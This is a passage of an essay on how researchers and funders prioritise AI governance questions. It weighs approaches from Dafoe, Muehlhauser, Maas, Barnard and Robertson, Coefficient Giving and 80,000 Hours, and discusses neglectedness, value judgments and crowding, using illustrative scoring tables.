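Some researchers avoid relying on a single ranking. Dafoe was willing to advise individuals on what to work on, but thought the research community needed a vast range of work and that people should specialise according to their advantages, interests and insights. This approach protects the field against a mistaken ranking, but is less helpful to a funder with money for only five projects.

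In 2020, Dafoe gave another reason for breadth, based on two models of how research does good. In the "product model", the value comes from the answer, as when vaccine research produces a vaccine. In the "field-building model", it also comes from training researchers, attracting experts from other subjects and giving thoughtful people the credibility and contacts to advise decision-makers. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from sources other than the research product.

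One of Dafoe's examples was the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, technical details and personalities, which nobody in 1913 could have planned for. Similarly, a plan written now for verifying a limit on AI training might turn out to be unusable in real negotiations, but the people who wrote it would be better prepared to write another.

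The 80% is a personal estimate, and it doesn't by itself change which question to choose. If every question produced five times as much value as its answer alone, all the scores in the tables would rise by the same factor. The field-building model affects the order only if some questions are better than others for training people or building contacts. For example, it could favour A because researchers who work on current lawsuits meet judges and officials. Dafoe still thought most people should aim to produce good research, since the other benefits tend to come from doing so.

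Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, doubted in 2021 that the field knew what to aim for. He thought it lacked "strategic clarity", meaning a good understanding of which goals would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people, he found very little consensus on which goals would be better to pursue than doing nothing. They disagreed on basic questions, such as whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce existential risk.

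Muehlhauser advised people to give extra weight to learning and building skills when choosing a project. They could spend years earning credibility and preparing for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Those who wanted to do strategy research could take on narrow questions that more experienced people had identified as useful. The advice made sense given such a wide range of dates, but if AI can soon replace the best researchers, someone starting out in 2026 may not have years to prepare.

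Muehlhauser also warned that several people had already tried to produce strategic clarity without much success. A reader replied that hardly anyone had taken basic steps such as listing plausible goals or working through scenarios, and that such work looked neglected and reasonably tractable. The lack of results could mean that the work is very hard, which would lower its score, or that few people have done it properly, which would raise it.

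The think tank Rethink Priorities took one of those steps with its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but broader than a single intervention. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an example. In October and November 2022, the researchers sent the survey to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about long-term AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what other goals they would add and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was. It also asked for their "theory of victory", or overall plan for how humanity could handle transformative AI well.

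Rethink Priorities announced the survey in 2023 but shares a summary of the results only on request, with rules about passing them on. The announcement doesn't include ratings of the goals, so readers can't use it to check whether experts had begun to agree. One of the researchers later said that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists. The researcher also warned that the list of goals might have some odd omissions because the survey came before ChatGPT and the political interest that followed. A new survey would be more useful for deciding what to fund in 2026.

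Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, classified the approaches themselves. The list has 15 perspectives, each with its own assumptions about AI and politics. Some of them recommend quite different work:

- **Exploratory:** Do research first, because people know too little to act safely.
- **Anticipatory:** Adopt policies now that are written for future transformative AI.
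- **Path-setting:** Regulate today's AI in ways that set good precedents.
- **Adaptation-enabling:** Keep institutions flexible so that they can change later.
- **Coalitional:** Build advanced AI in a joint programme to avoid a race.
- **Containing:** Coordinate to delay advanced AI or prevent anyone from building it.

The last entry, "Perspective X", is for anything Maas hadn't thought of. One reader identified with 10 of the perspectives and saw no reason to choose one, since people could pursue many of them together. Maas agreed that a portfolio was probably best under uncertainty, but pointed out that some approaches conflict. For example, someone with the anticipatory view would talk openly to officials about AGI, while some people with the path-setting view would avoid the subject.

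Maas also explained how a change in beliefs would change the portfolio. The default was a mix of approaches that provide information or keep options open. If advanced AI was coming extremely soon and there was a reasonable chance of making it safe, Maas would switch to anticipatory policies and engineering work on the first AGI. If the chance of making it safe was extremely low, Maas would choose containment. These rules are more useful than a fixed ranking because they specify in advance what evidence should change the plan. They would be more useful with numbers, since people can disagree about what "extremely soon" means.

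The importance of Question C depends on the researcher's perspective. Verification is central to the containing perspective because states need to know that nobody is breaking the agreement, while under the exploratory perspective it is one of many options worth studying. A researcher who takes the partisan perspective, also on Maas's list, wants to help a chosen developer win the race safely and may see a limit on training as an obstacle.

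### Categories in actual use

Lists of research ideas seldom follow one of the tidy schemes. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson group projects under headings that include regulation, computing power, corporate governance, international governance, misuse, tests of AI systems, China and information security. These headings mix types of intervention, such as regulation, with a risk (misuse) and a country (China). A paper on Chinese access to chips could go under China or computing power. This overlap matters little to someone looking for a project, because either heading leads to the right discussion.

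Barnard and Robertson favour questions where additional work seems most useful, and they call for more statistical research. They suggest estimating how changes in liability law affected accident rates in industries with rare but large accidents, such as oil. The findings would help with question A, but they think law professors are unlikely to do this work because it needs statistical skills. They also ask what made the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, so effective, which could help with question C.

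They acknowledge that the selection is personal. Neither had held a research or implementation job in AI governance, and the list reflects what Barnard especially considers important. Barnard doubts that international agreements on AI will matter very much, so the questions on that subject are mostly about whether they could. Someone who thinks a treaty is essential would list different questions under the same heading.

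Funders' categories have more direct consequences because they can determine who applies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in six areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It also allowed exceptional applications outside these areas, but all applications had to be relevant to catastrophic risks from AI.

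A project on question A would fit the law heading, which mentions liability, but a study limited to chatbots and children would probably fail the catastrophic risk test. A project on B would be unlikely to qualify unless it connected lasting inequality to a much larger danger. C could go under technical or international governance, and D under strategic analysis. The catastrophic risk test excludes more projects than any of the headings, which are types of work.

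Coefficient Giving then judged applications on other grounds. The main criteria were whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's record and the applicant's judgment. The first covers both importance and tractability, and the other two correspond to personal fit. Neglectedness was not a main criterion. For full applications, it also asked about cost and possible harm. First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years.

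The same funder has used a very different category elsewhere. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced a Coefficient Giving programme on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with $10–30 million available. The programme covered research, policy and putting policy into practice, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. It excluded projects to build new AI tools for specific health problems. A version of question B about how algorithmic scoring affects people's health in poorer countries might have fitted this call, although it would probably have failed the other call's test for catastrophic risk. Someone who read only one of the calls could badly misjudge what the funder was willing to support.

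O'Brien and colleagues sorted their advice to funders by how long the work takes and what it costs. They recommended spending under $10 million in the first two years on tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for supervising AI and ways to study how AI systems interact. Larger projects on the security of AI infrastructure would take two to five years and more than $10 million. Their survey covered only technical research, but the same division could separate the fast plan for C from the slow one. A heading such as "international governance" would not separate them.

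### Value judgments in the scores

A single score can make a moral choice look like an expert measurement. The tables of equivalents that 80,000 Hours uses give an importance score of 10 both to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year and to reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.01%. Whether the two are equally important depends on how much future people count. If only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, and each has 40 healthy years left, a 0.01% cut in the risk saves about 32 million years of healthy life in total. A programme that saves 10 million years of healthy life every year would match that in a little over three years.

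80,000 Hours acknowledges that these comparisons are extremely uncertain, depend on value judgments and rest on reasoning it hasn't fully explained. It measures importance mainly by the interests of future generations, but tells readers with other values to use a different definition. The choice of definition matters most for question D, where much of the benefit might go to people who don't exist yet. Dividing D's importance by 100 in the invented tables would rank it last whether superhuman AI arrives in 2029 or 2045.

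For their survey's ratings of importance, O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. A disaster that killed 101 people and one that killed everyone would both count. This simple definition is easier for people with different views to use, but a research area that could help prevent extinction can get the same score as one that prevents much smaller accidents.

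Choosing without scores also involves value judgments, and these are usually harder for others to examine. A funder can address the objection by publishing separate scores for different sets of values. If C ranks highly whether one cares mainly about people alive now or about future generations, that disagreement doesn't affect the decision about C. If D's rank changes completely between the two, the funder has to defend a moral position.

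### Work that is easy to name

Defining a problem narrowly can make it look more promising. As 80,000 Hours points out, "combating malaria" will score higher than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, someone could separate "checking the location of chips" from the rest of question C. It would look highly tractable, while the diplomacy needed to make it useful would stay in a broader category with a lower score. The comparison is fair only if all the problems are defined at about the same level of detail.

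Choosing research by tractability favours work with a clear plan. Under Dafoe's tests for tractability, such as whether a question can be studied in isolation, a chip experiment does better than a study of who should control superhuman AI. O'Brien and colleagues admit that asking what $10 million could achieve in two years puts slower research at a disadvantage.

Their way of recruiting experts may have had a similar effect. They mainly invited researchers who were first authors on important papers in each area, which left no one to invite from areas without established papers. Respondents were therefore often judging the value of their own specialities, which may help explain why 52 of the 53 considered at least one area both important and tractable.

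Neglectedness is supposed to correct for this by rewarding unfamiliar problems, but it works badly when a project has no value until it is finished. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours' method for this, and also for ignoring how steeply returns diminish in a particular field. An inspection system might need ten specialists, including engineers, lawyers and diplomats. If nobody is working on it, it looks extremely neglected, and a logarithmic formula would give the first person to join most of the credit. But that person may achieve nothing alone, and the system might not work until the tenth joins.

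For projects like that, a funder should score the whole team instead of one extra researcher. *Against neglectedness* also argues that even a brief look at a problem gives much better evidence than its neglectedness alone. Funders could reserve some money for proposals that fit none of their headings and spend a few days examining each promising one. This would help question B, which is hard to divide into short projects and fits no obvious heading in the Barnard and Robertson list.

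### When everyone moves to the same gap

A ranking can also become wrong because people follow it. In the invented tables, with superhuman AI in 2045, C has 100 researchers and a value of 1.2 for one more, compared with 0.4 for D. If N is the number of people working on C, its value for one more is

120 / N.

After 200 people join, N is 300 and the value falls to 0.4, the same as D's. If 600 join instead because they all read the same ranking, it falls to 0.17, below both D and B. Several hundred people complete governance fellowships each year, so a shift of that size is possible, although they would be unlikely to all choose the same question.

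The best division for a group therefore differs from the best choice for one person. With these numbers, the first 200 newcomers should work on C, and later ones should split six to one between C and D. To do this, they would need to know what others were planning. 80,000 Hours suggests taking likely future resources into account but has no general method for doing so. Dafoe's advice to follow comparative advantage and interest helps somewhat, since a lawyer and a chip engineer who read the same ranking would still choose differently.

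O'Brien and colleagues argue that without a ranking, newcomers and funders may crowd into the most visible laboratories and the most popular methods, leaving more useful work without support. Publishing a ranking could correct that at first but cause new crowding later. Updating the number of researchers on each question every year would reduce this problem, as long as the count included funded projects that hadn't published anything yet.

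Some gaps stay open even after funders point them out. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving reports that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome from transformative AI have no significant project working on them. Examples include policy work in important but neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. It attributes these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. Crowding is therefore a greater risk for questions that a junior researcher can start on alone than for work that needs an experienced founder.

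After closing its general call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving moved more of its staff to finding and filling critical gaps directly. A funder can keep projects from crowding into the same areas this way because it knows which ones it has already funded. But only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and if most of them use similar categories, research on a question outside those categories may go unfunded.
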